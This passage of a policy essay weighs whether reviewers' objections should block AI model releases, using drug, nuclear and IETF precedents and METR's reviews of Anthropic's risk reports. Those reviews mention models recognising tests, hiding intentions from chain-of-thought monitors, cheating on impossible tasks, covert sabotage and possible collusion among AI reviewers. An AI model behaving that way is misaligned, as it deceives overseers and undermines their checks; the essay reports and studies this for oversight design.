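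This is the most uncomfortable result of the middle view, because the reviewer may be right. The IETF recognised the same difficulty. A director who thinks a document is fundamentally flawed should normally abstain, but in extremely rare cases may block it with a Discuss to prevent significant damage to the internet. An AI rule could have a similar exception based on the number of reviewers. If most of a model's evaluators signed the same theoretical objection, the official would have to rule on it before release. The exception should be strictest for open weights.

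### How thresholds fail

Reviewers who know that only blocking objections get attention have a reason to inflate the others, for example by presenting a doubt about method as missing evidence or a minor gap as a catastrophic one. Written criteria reduce this less than one might hope. The IESG acknowledges in its statement that different directors apply different standards when deciding what merits a Discuss. Jari Arkko (2014) wrote in a message to an IETF mailing list that no one's personal preference should stop an informed consensus. He thought the list of improper grounds for a Discuss could be stronger, because some entries carry caveats.

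ONR's grades partly solve this problem. An inspector can begin with a query and upgrade it later if the answer is poor, so there is less need to start with the most serious grade. Overrides also help if someone counts them. A reviewer whom officials repeatedly overrule is either careless or working to a different standard, and the published reasons would show which.

Whoever interprets the criteria can also make them meaningless without changing the wording. Anthropic's list, for example, relies on the terms "significant risk", "sufficient time" and "qualified". The people with the most at stake will also lobby over the wording itself. When the FDA wrote its rules on clinical holds in the 1980s, several commenters welcomed codifying them, but a number objected to the proposed grounds and procedures, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

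Who controls the criteria also matters. The IESG writes the rules that limit its own veto, and Nottingham proposed giving the wider IETF community control of them. The equivalent danger for AI is that a developer's safety framework defines which objections count, and the developer can revise it before its next release. The criteria should be set in law or regulation, with public notice of any change.

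Pressure for speed can weaken criteria even if their wording stays the same. The British government wants to build reactors faster, and ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* describes regulators' changes meant to deliver assessments within two years, about half the earlier timetable. ONR insists in its *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* that it will maintain its standards. It may well do so, since much of the old timetable was spent waiting for documents. But an inspector with half the time has more reason to class a concern as something the operator can settle later.

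A developer that shops for a lenient reviewer can defeat every test, because the objection never gets written. Companies cannot switch regulators, so the FDA and ONR face little of this problem, even though ONR charges companies for its work. The FRONTIER Act would let AI developers choose their own verifiers. A lenient verifier would be especially valuable to them under cabined discretion, because the agency could not substitute its own view of the risk.

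Anthropic anticipates this and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases. Pooled funding would keep any evaluator from being paid by a single developer. These are good ideas, but random assignment needs enough interchangeable evaluators. Few groups can do this work today, and an embedded team needs time to learn a company's systems.

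A developer could also get a favorable review by asking a strict reviewer to examine only the parts of a model that the developer expects to pass. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation declines to assess a design if the company has left out features that the regulator needs to judge it. AI reviewers could refuse narrow reviews on the same principle, but this would work only if the developer could not go to a less strict reviewer.

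## How often objections are right, and what mistakes cost

Letting objections block a release will sometimes hold back a safe model, while treating them as advice will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous one. Which rule is better depends on how often objections are right and how much harm each mistake does. Nobody has good figures for either, but simple arithmetic helps identify which figures matter most.

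### A break-even formula

Take one objection that is still open on the planned release date, and define five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the objection is sound.
- *h* is the expected loss if the release goes ahead over a sound objection.
- *a* is the chance that a regulator upholds a sound objection in time to prevent that loss.
- *c* is the cost of each day of delay.
- *T* is the number of days it takes to clear the objection.

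Under the blocking default, the release waits whether or not the objection is sound, which costs *cT*. Under the advisory default, the loss follows only if the objection is sound and the regulator fails to act in time, so the expected loss is *qh*(1 − *a*). To a first approximation, blocking is better when

*q* · *h* · (1 − *a*) > *c* · *T*

The break-even value of *q* is therefore *cT* divided by *h*(1 − *a*).

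In an invented example, delay costs $10 million a day, clearing the objection takes 30 days, and the regulator upholds half of all sound objections in time. The hold therefore costs $300 million. If *h* is $1 billion, blocking is better only when the objection has more than a 60 per cent chance of being sound. If *h* is $100 billion, that threshold falls to 0.6 per cent, so blocking is better even if 99 objections in 100 are wrong.

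The formula overstates the cost of blocking in two ways. First, blocking adds no delay when a regulator upholds the objection, sound or not, because the release would then wait under the advisory default too. Second, delay is worthwhile when the objection is sound, since a developer that had found the same fault itself would presumably have stopped to fix it. If *b* is the chance that a regulator upholds an unsound objection, the extra delay from blocking costs *cT*[1 − *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*]. With *h* at $1 billion and *b* at 0.1, the break-even *q* drops from 0.6 to about 0.44. With *h* at $100 billion, it hardly changes.

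Other omitted factors favour the advisory default. A hold prevents only some of the harm, because an official may override the objection, the fix may fail, or a rival may release a similar model anyway. So *h* should include only the losses that the hold would prevent.

An objection is sound if it is right about the safety case, even if the model is harmless. For example, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a definition of severe harm would probably have hurt nobody. So *h* has to be an average over sound objections, many of which would have led to nothing and perhaps a few to disaster. If ignoring a sound objection has a one in a hundred chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, *h* is only $10 million, and a 30-day hold at these prices would not be worth it even if the objection were certainly sound.

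### Why the answer turns on *h* and *a*

The table gives the break-even *q* for the same $300 million hold.

| Chance that the regulator acts in time (*a*) | *h* = $1 billion | *h* = $10 billion | *h* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | Never worth blocking | 30% | 3% |

Two people could agree completely about how reliable reviewers are and still disagree about whether an objection should block release by default. Someone who thinks the regulator is good and the likely harm modest should almost never want an objection to block, while someone who expects a slow regulator and very large harms should want nearly every objection to block.

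*How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin 2026) put the revenue that Anthropic was losing by withholding its Mythos model in the billions of dollars. Amodei has since written, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June. At the invented figure of $10 million a day, a four-month delay would cost about $1.2 billion, so that figure may be somewhat low.

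Lost revenue is a crude measure, though. Some customers will have spent the money with a rival, which is a loss to Anthropic but not to society. Others will have lost something worth more to them than the price. Amodei also says the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before models with these cyber skills became widely available. Even so, most reasonable estimates of *c* probably lie within a factor of ten of each other.

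Estimates of *h* can differ by a factor of thousands. The DeepMind reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, whereas a pandemic could cost trillions, and the chance that a given fault would lead to either is mostly guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues describe open problems in assessing the severity and likelihood of harm, in setting how much risk to accept, and in deciding on deployment.

The value of *a* is no better known, because no regulator has a record of ruling on reviewers' objections to frontier models. The June order against Fable 5 shows that the US government can act fast, but it can't be counted as a success because nobody has established whether the concern behind it was sound. If no authority has the power to restrict a model, as under OpenAI's blueprint, *a* is zero. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the break-even *q* five times higher, so a better regulator would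 strengthen the case for the advisory default more than any argument about reviewers' mistakes.

Anthropic already makes a similar choice with the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Amodei wrote that "having very low false negatives means having significant false positives", and that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. He accepts this because missing a dangerous request could do enormous harm. The same reasoning partly supports letting unresolved objections about biological risks block a release by default. But wrongly blocking a release harms everyone who would have used the model, which is much worse than wrongly refusing a biologist's question.

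### Several reviewers

In their open letter, the evaluators asked for several evaluating organisations at each company. Having several would change how often a release is stopped by mistake. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

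Under the blocking default, reviewers work much like a hierarchy, because each of them has to be satisfied. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to a safe model 10 per cent of the time and misses an unsafe one 40 per cent of the time. With five independent reviewers, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one objects to a safe model, and about a 1 per cent chance (0.4⁵) that all five miss an unsafe one.

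In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also asked how much consensus a committee should require. For the same invented reviewers, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule for blocking a release | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 10% | 40% |
| At least one of five objects | 41% | 1% |
| At least two of five object | 8% | 9% |
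| At least three of five object | 1% | 32% |

Requiring two objectors out of five does better on both counts than relying on a single reviewer. Whether one objector or two should be needed to block a release again depends on *h*. With the costs from the first example, and counting delay as a loss only when the model is safe, letting one objector block is better if more than 72 per cent of models are unsafe when *h* is $1 billion, or more than about 2.5 per cent when *h* is $100 billion. This is a reason to let one reviewer block an open-weight release on biological grounds but to require a second objector for lesser harms.

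All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but real reviewers often won't. They may run the same tests, rely on the same data from the developer, or share a theory about what a dangerous model looks like. A model that hid its abilities from one set of tests would hide them from everyone who used those tests. Five reviewers who always agree perform the same as one, blocking 10 per cent of safe models and missing 40 per cent of unsafe ones. If they act as one reviewer half the time and judge independently the other half, they block about 25 per cent of safe models and miss about 21 per cent of unsafe ones.

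Correlation therefore makes the blocking default less disruptive but much less protective, and it makes a second reviewer's agreement weaker evidence that an objection is sound. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises the same problem about AI reviewers and recommends that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, in case one misses something or colludes. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but Claude is a poor choice of independent reviewer for an argument about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

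### Whether a veto makes reviewers keep quiet

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers object whenever they are worried. A 1998 paper by the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gives a reason to doubt this. It models juries that must be unanimous to convict, where each juror has some private evidence that may be misleading. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who reasons from that case will conclude that everybody else has seen signs of guilt, and may vote to convict despite having evidence of innocence. So a rule meant to protect the innocent can convict more of them than a majority rule would, and making the jury larger does not solve the problem.

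Release takes the place of conviction here, since under the blocking default it needs every reviewer's assent. If the five reviewers are the same as before and one model in five is unsafe, a worried reviewer who knows nothing about the others' views should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 60 per cent. But the objection changes the outcome only if the other four are satisfied, and in that case the chance is about 5.5 per cent. If *h* is $10 billion, this is just under the break-even of 6 per cent, so even a reviewer who cares only about the public might say nothing. Once some worried reviewers stay silent, silence becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe, so others will still speak up. But if each reviewer voiced only half of their worries, an unsafe model would draw no objection 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if they voiced them all.

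The jury analogy is weak in several respects. Jurors in the basic model vote once without conferring, whereas reviewers can read each other's reasons and ask questions. A reviewer's objection is also rarely final, because the developer can answer it and an official may override it. Finally, the basic model assumes that all jurors have evidence about the same fact. If one reviewer tests whether an AI model helps users with pathogens and another studies deception, the first reviewer's lack of objection is not evidence about whether the second's concern is right.

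Reviewers who depend on developers for their income also have a more ordinary reason to stay quiet. The analogy supports the narrower point that people with a veto may set a higher bar for objecting than people who only give advice. Reviewers can reduce this effect by writing down their doubts before seeing anyone else's, and by recording mild doubts without blocking the release, as British nuclear inspectors do with a query.

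### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public record of an outside reviewer's objections comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it considers the risk from its models to be low, much as it would in a safety case. METR grades its objections by their effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one adds real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical one probably would change it.

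METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new, compared with six and 17 in an earlier draft. One of the significant issues was that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

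METR was also right to ask about training. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and such a penalty could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The problem came up again in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to Mowshowitz's summary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

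In the post that accompanied the 2025 report, Anthropic said that its team largely agreed with METR's review and with one by its own staff, but did not endorse every concern. Anthropic thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

METR next reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6, beginning in February 2026. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had revised its report enough for METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. Private correspondence had also settled some objections. For example, METR had asked whether the model admitted in its reasoning that it was cheating on impossible tasks, and it withdrew the point when Anthropic said the model generally did. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its covert sabotage experiments was flawed and that the model was probably worse at covert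 sabotage than reported. This made METR a little less worried about the model but a little more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed errors.

METR kept two major objections. First, the model might recognise artificial scenarios, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence about its aims. Second, Anthropic had shown too little to establish an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their minds only after the company followed up.

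The survey came up again in the spring, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's lowest option was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50 per cent, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1 per cent or 45. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question. In the original version of the review (METR, 2026), METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. METR expected the company to correct the statement and dropped the objection from the updated version.

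METR still judged the report's evidence inadequate, yet agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some objections critical. Some of the evidence that reassured METR was therefore available only because the model had been released. A supporter of the advisory default can fairly say that a hold would have delayed this evidence, but if the objection had pointed to a real danger, the public would have learned of it by being exposed to it.

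METR had also objected in the spring that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. Later evidence supports the objection. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

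The speed-up came largely from later, unreleased models, so this does not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. METR also told readers of the press coverage to be careful with the estimate. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the analysis.

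One open disagreement is whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold as already crossed. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

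### How little this settles

There are far too few of these reviews to estimate *q*. They cover one reviewer and one developer, and nobody neutral has gone back to judge which objections were right. METR itself decided when an answer was good enough, often based on private messages that outsiders cannot read. Some objections concerned wording or emphasis and may be neither right nor wrong.

Anthropic's influence over what METR publishes also limits what METR's record can show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic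 in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which answers part of the complaint, though it accepts free access to models. Its objections do not read like those of a captive reviewer. But friendly reviewers may fail to raise some objections, and a published review would not show which ones.

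The record is a little more useful on *T*. Anthropic cleared eight objections in six days by revising its report, but its August 2026 report still listed evaluation awareness, which METR had raised in October 2025, as a limitation. At the invented price of $10 million a day, a six-day hold costs $60 million, and with *h* at $1 billion and *a* at 0.5 the break-even *q* is 12 per cent. A nine-month hold would cost about $2.7 billion and could be worth it only if *h* exceeded $5.4 billion. This supports the middle view's distinction between objections that a developer can answer and those that nobody yet can.

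METR rated no objection critical in any of its three reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, and each time it agreed that the risk was low. Several of its objections correctly criticised the argument but didn't show that the model was dangerous. If that pattern is typical, *q* is high and *h* is small. But a few months without a disaster, with only a few models, can't rule out a rare one. For the largest harms, the break-even rate is 0.6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than that share of objections point to serious danger, researchers would need about 500 in a row that didn't.

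Outside METR's reviews, the attack on Hugging Face seemed to bear out the two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring. But they were staff complaining about security, not reviewers objecting to a safety case, and their complaint became public because something went wrong. Nobody reports the warnings that executives ignored without consequence, so a list of famous warnings would make objections look more reliable than they are. Drug regulators can count the products they approved in a hurry and later had to restrict, but no one keeps a comparable list of objections to AI models and what became of them.

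## How each default shifts the burden of proof

Nobody knows how often reviewers' objections are right, so officials will often have to rule on one without enough evidence to settle it. The side that bears the burden of persuasion then loses if doubt remains. If the release date arrives before anyone has ruled, the outcome depends on the default instead.

### Default and burden are separate choices

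A rule that holds back a release does not necessarily make the developer prove the model safe, and a rule that lets the release go ahead does not necessarily make the regulator prove it dangerous. In formal hearings under American law, though, the burden usually does fall this way, because whoever asks an agency for an order normally has to prove the case for it. A company that needs permission to sell is asking for an order. If the company is free to sell, the regulator has to ask for an order to stop it.

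The Department of Labor used to award benefits to sick miners when the evidence on both sides was equally strong. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that the miner should lose in such cases. But Congress can write a different rule into a statute, so it could put the burden on AI developers without making their releases wait.

The table shows who wins under each combination, assuming that a reviewer has objected and that a reviewer who runs out of time records the unfinished work as an objection.

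| Default and burden of persuasion | The authority rules, but the evidence is evenly balanced | The reviewer runs out of time | Nobody acts on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, burden on the developer | Objector | Objector | Objector |
| Blocking, burden on the regulator | Developer | Objector | Objector |
| Advisory, burden on the developer | Objector | Developer | Developer |
| Advisory, burden on the regulator | Developer | Developer | Developer |

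The burden of proof determines the outcome only when the authority rules. In the other two situations, the default determines it. If a reviewer runs out of time without objecting, the release would go ahead even under the blocking default, because there is no objection to clear. Modern drug law is stricter because a company needs approval, not just the absence of an objection.

The burden of proof matters most when the law also sets a demanding standard of proof. Suppose the side with the burden must show that its claim is at least 90 per cent likely to be true, and the official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is acceptably safe. A developer with the burden would lose, and so would a regulator. The same is true for any estimate between 10 and 90 per cent. If the side with the burden had to show only that its claim was more likely true than not, the burden would matter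 only when the estimate was exactly 50 per cent, which is rare.

Now suppose that 100 objections fall in that wide middle range, and the authority rules on 20 of them before the planned release dates. If the developer bears the burden, the blocking default stops all 100 releases and the advisory default stops 20. If the regulator bears it, the blocking default stops 80 and the advisory default stops none. Changing the default changes the outcome in the 80 cases without a timely ruling, while changing the burden changes it in the other 20. The burden would matter more than the default only if the authority ruled on more than half of the objections in time.

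### The burden under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has an advisory default, but the burden changes as an objection moves from the IVO to the Secretary of Commerce.

The IVO judges whether a developer's protection is adequate. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as protection "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO that couldn't tell whether the benefits were greater would presumably have to report a weakness, so doubt would count against the developer. But the developer would lose little by failing, because it could usually keep releasing models.

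Doubt starts to favour the developer when the IVO considers a referral. The IVO must refer a model to the Secretary only if it determines that the protection is inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", so an IVO that merely suspects this has no duty to refer.

The Secretary then has to answer a narrower question than the IVO did. An emergency order depends on whether the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition of that phrase doesn't mention benefits. The Secretary could therefore restrict a very useful model without showing that its risks outweigh its benefits, but could also consider the benefits and decide not to act. But the Secretary might have no power over a model that fails the IVO's test. For example, an IVO might conclude that a new model adds little to its predecessor and that the developer's monitoring is too weak, but find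 no sign of a present danger.

After a provisional order, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

This burden may be lighter than it sounds. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of wrongdoing. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than showing that the belief is probably true. If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, the Secretary could win with evenly balanced evidence. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would also decide whether the Secretary had met the burden. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious,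 an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so judges who disagreed with an order would still have to uphold it if it was reasonable and lawful.

The Act makes an order fairly easy to defend once the Secretary has issued it, but getting the Secretary to issue one and keep it in force is harder. A provisional order would lapse within seven days of the hearing decision unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. If the office was too busy to renew it, the restriction would end even if the danger remained. The objection could therefore become advisory again every three months, even after a regulator had upheld it.

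These details come from the July text, and Trahan's rewrite may change them.

### Courts and the failure to act

A developer that disagreed with a final order could sue, but someone who thought the Secretary should have issued an order would find it much harder to get a court to hear the case.

In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused. The appeals court sided with the prisoners, starting from a general presumption that judges can review agency decisions, at least to check that they are not arbitrary. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

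The Environmental Law Reporter's *Heckler v. Chaney* summarises the Court's reasons. An agency has to weigh the facts against its budget and priorities, which it understands better than a court does. A decision not to enforce also usually doesn't threaten important liberties, and the Court compared it to a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. Ballotpedia's *Heckler v. Chaney* quotes his view that the dangers of inaction were "too important, too prevalent, and too multifaceted to admit of a single facile solution". His objection applies well to frontier models. The argument about liberty concerns the company that the agency would have regulated. If the Secretary ignored a referral about a model that gave out unpublished help with a pathogen, the public would be in danger even though the developer's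 liberty was intact.

The presumption has exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains that a court can review an agency's refusal to enforce if Congress gave the agency meaningful standards for using its powers. A court may also be able to review a refusal if the agency's non-enforcement policy is so extreme that the agency has abandoned its duties.

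A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. 706(1), requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In a 2004 case about whether the Bureau of Land Management was protecting wild land in Utah, the Supreme Court allowed such claims only for discrete actions that the law requires, as Konrad explains in *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness*. The Bureau had a duty to prevent damage to the land's wilderness character, but that duty was too general for a court to enforce under this provision.

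A lawsuit over an ignored FRONTIER Act referral would probably fail both tests. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to, and doesn't have to answer a referral. If Congress required a written answer to each referral by a fixed date, a court could order the Secretary to decide, but couldn't dictate the decision. If the bill also listed the circumstances that call for an order, judges would have a standard to apply.

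Under a blocking default, official inaction harms the developer. If the law gave an official a week to rule on an objection, a developer still waiting in the third week could ask a court to compel the ruling, because it would be a discrete action required by law. Courts are often patient with overworked agencies, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the hold. Still, the developer would have a stronger claim than a member of the public has when a regulator does nothing under the advisory default.

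The default can also determine whether there is a decision to challenge. Under the blocking default, an official who thinks an objection is weak and wants the release to go ahead has to override the objection and give reasons. Under the advisory default, the official can get the same release on the same evidence by doing nothing. Goldberg (2017), in an essay on *Chaney*, criticises the distinction between action and inaction on similar grounds, arguing that it is easy to manipulate and distracts courts from what is really at stake. Goldberg would modify the distinction but keep it because it also has benefits.

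### Whether an advisory default returns the burden to the regulator

Supporters of the blocking default sometimes say that a law that places the burden of proof on developers can in practice shift it back to the regulator by letting releases go ahead. A dispute over antibiotics in animal feed shows how this can happen.

In 1977 the FDA announced that makers had not shown some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed to be safe, and offered them a hearing at which they would have had to prove safety. The FDA never held the hearing, so the makers never had to prove it, and the drugs stayed on sale. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 2011. Three years later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. FDA*, the appeals court held that the law did not compel the FDA to start the process that might have led to withdrawal, and that the agency could refuse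 petitions asking it to do so. According to the *Harvard Law Review* note *Administrative Law Recent Case*, the court did review the refusal, despite *Chaney*.

The legal burden of persuasion stayed with the makers throughout those 37 years, but the FDA had to start the case, which could mean years of staff work against companies with good lawyers. The FDA also preferred to persuade companies to change voluntarily, so its inaction was partly a choice. The claim is right about the practical effect, but only when upholding an objection takes the regulator a lot of work.

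The advisory default would shift very little work to the regulator if the regulator could uphold an objection with a short notice that the safety case lacked a definition. But under the FRONTIER Act, a final order requires a hearing if the developer wants one, a written finding with a factual basis, and a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant methods. These are reasonable protections for a company facing an emergency order, but they also mean that the Secretary's staff would have to do a lot of work before a developer had to answer for a gap in its evidence.

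### Whether a blocking default lets an objector win without proof

Critics of the blocking default have the opposite complaint, that an objector can stop a release without proving anything. This is true until someone rules on the objection, even if the law puts the burden of proof on the regulator, as the second row of the table shows. The developer would then win every close ruling, but the ruling may come too late if the product will be worth much less in three months.

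The law can keep a careless objection from affecting the release by giving the objector a burden of production, such as the written grounds and evidence that the middle view requires before a hold begins. The FDA has to meet a similar requirement when it puts a clinical trial on hold.

The law should not require the objector to prove that the model is dangerous. If it did, a developer could defeat an objection by withholding the test records the reviewer would need as proof. DeepMind's reviewers could prove from the paper alone that the company had not defined severe harm. That is enough to show that the safety case was incomplete, and it seems fair to then require DeepMind to supply the definition.

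Under a well-designed blocking rule, an objector has to prove a fault in the argument for release, but not a fault in the model. Whether this burden is too light depends on how quickly someone rules on the objection. A rule that let a small fault in the argument stop a release for a year would be hard to defend.

### American drug law in 1938

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The law had not required its maker to test it for safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the government an application with safety test results before selling a new drug.

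The application took effect automatically on the 60th day unless the government acted. Officials could postpone that date to the 180th day, or refuse the application if the tests did not show that the drug was safe. The company therefore had the burden of persuasion, but it could start selling the drug if officials did nothing. The third row of the table shows this combination.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the evidence poor because many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies, and the company could not explain well how the body absorbed the drug. She repeatedly told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which meant the 60-day review period would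 start again when the company sent more information.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell about it, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. Merrell had none, and it complained to her superiors about the delay. In November 1961 a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. More than 10,000 children in other countries were born with deformities.

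If the review period had run only once, the longest possible postponement would have ended in March 1961, eight months before Lenz's warning, and thousands of American women might have taken thalidomide in that time. Kelsey prevented this by treating the application as new each time it was incomplete, which restarted the review period and turned an advisory default into something close to a blocking one. A less determined reviewer could have let the 60 days pass.

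The thalidomide case supports letting a reviewer block a release over missing evidence. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, so she could not have proved it. She knew only that Merrell had not shown the drug was safe. If she had been required to prove harm, it would have gone on sale.

Frances Kelsey's objection to thalidomide is only one case, and it is famous because she was right. We rarely hear about reviewers who held back a useful drug for a year over a doubt that proved unfounded. Her objection also didn't stop all use of the drug. Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA counted 17 American children born with deformities linked to the drug. Similarly, staff and selected testers may be using an AI model while its public release is on hold.

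### A similar clock for AI models

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, resembles the 1938 law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or up to 60 if necessary, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

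If the NSA finished its review in time, the developer would generally have to implement its recommendations before releasing the model. Otherwise, the developer could release the model despite any unfinished objection, however serious.

The bill is much stronger than the voluntary framework in the June executive order, which lets developers offer the government access for up to 30 days and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But it would leave the NSA's reviewers in the position that Kelsey avoided by restarting the clock. MeriTalk's account doesn't mention a rule for incomplete submissions. The bill should start the 30 days only when the developer has handed over everything on an agreed list. Otherwise a developer could benefit from sending its records late.

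### Drug approval after 1962

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962 after the thalidomide scandal, ended automatic approval and required the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company could no longer sell the drug just because the agency missed that deadline. The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked, which the 1938 law had not.

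By common estimates, drug review times rose from about seven months around 1960 to about 30 months by the late 1960s. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year after them. He concluded that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved.

Critics of Peltzman pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. A bigger difficulty here is that Congress changed two things at once, requiring companies to get permission and to run larger trials to show that their drugs worked. The extra trials probably account for much of the cost, so these figures can't isolate the effect of changing the default. Carpenter and Ezell similarly write that the main cost of drug regulation in general is the experiments before the agency's decision, not the decision itself.

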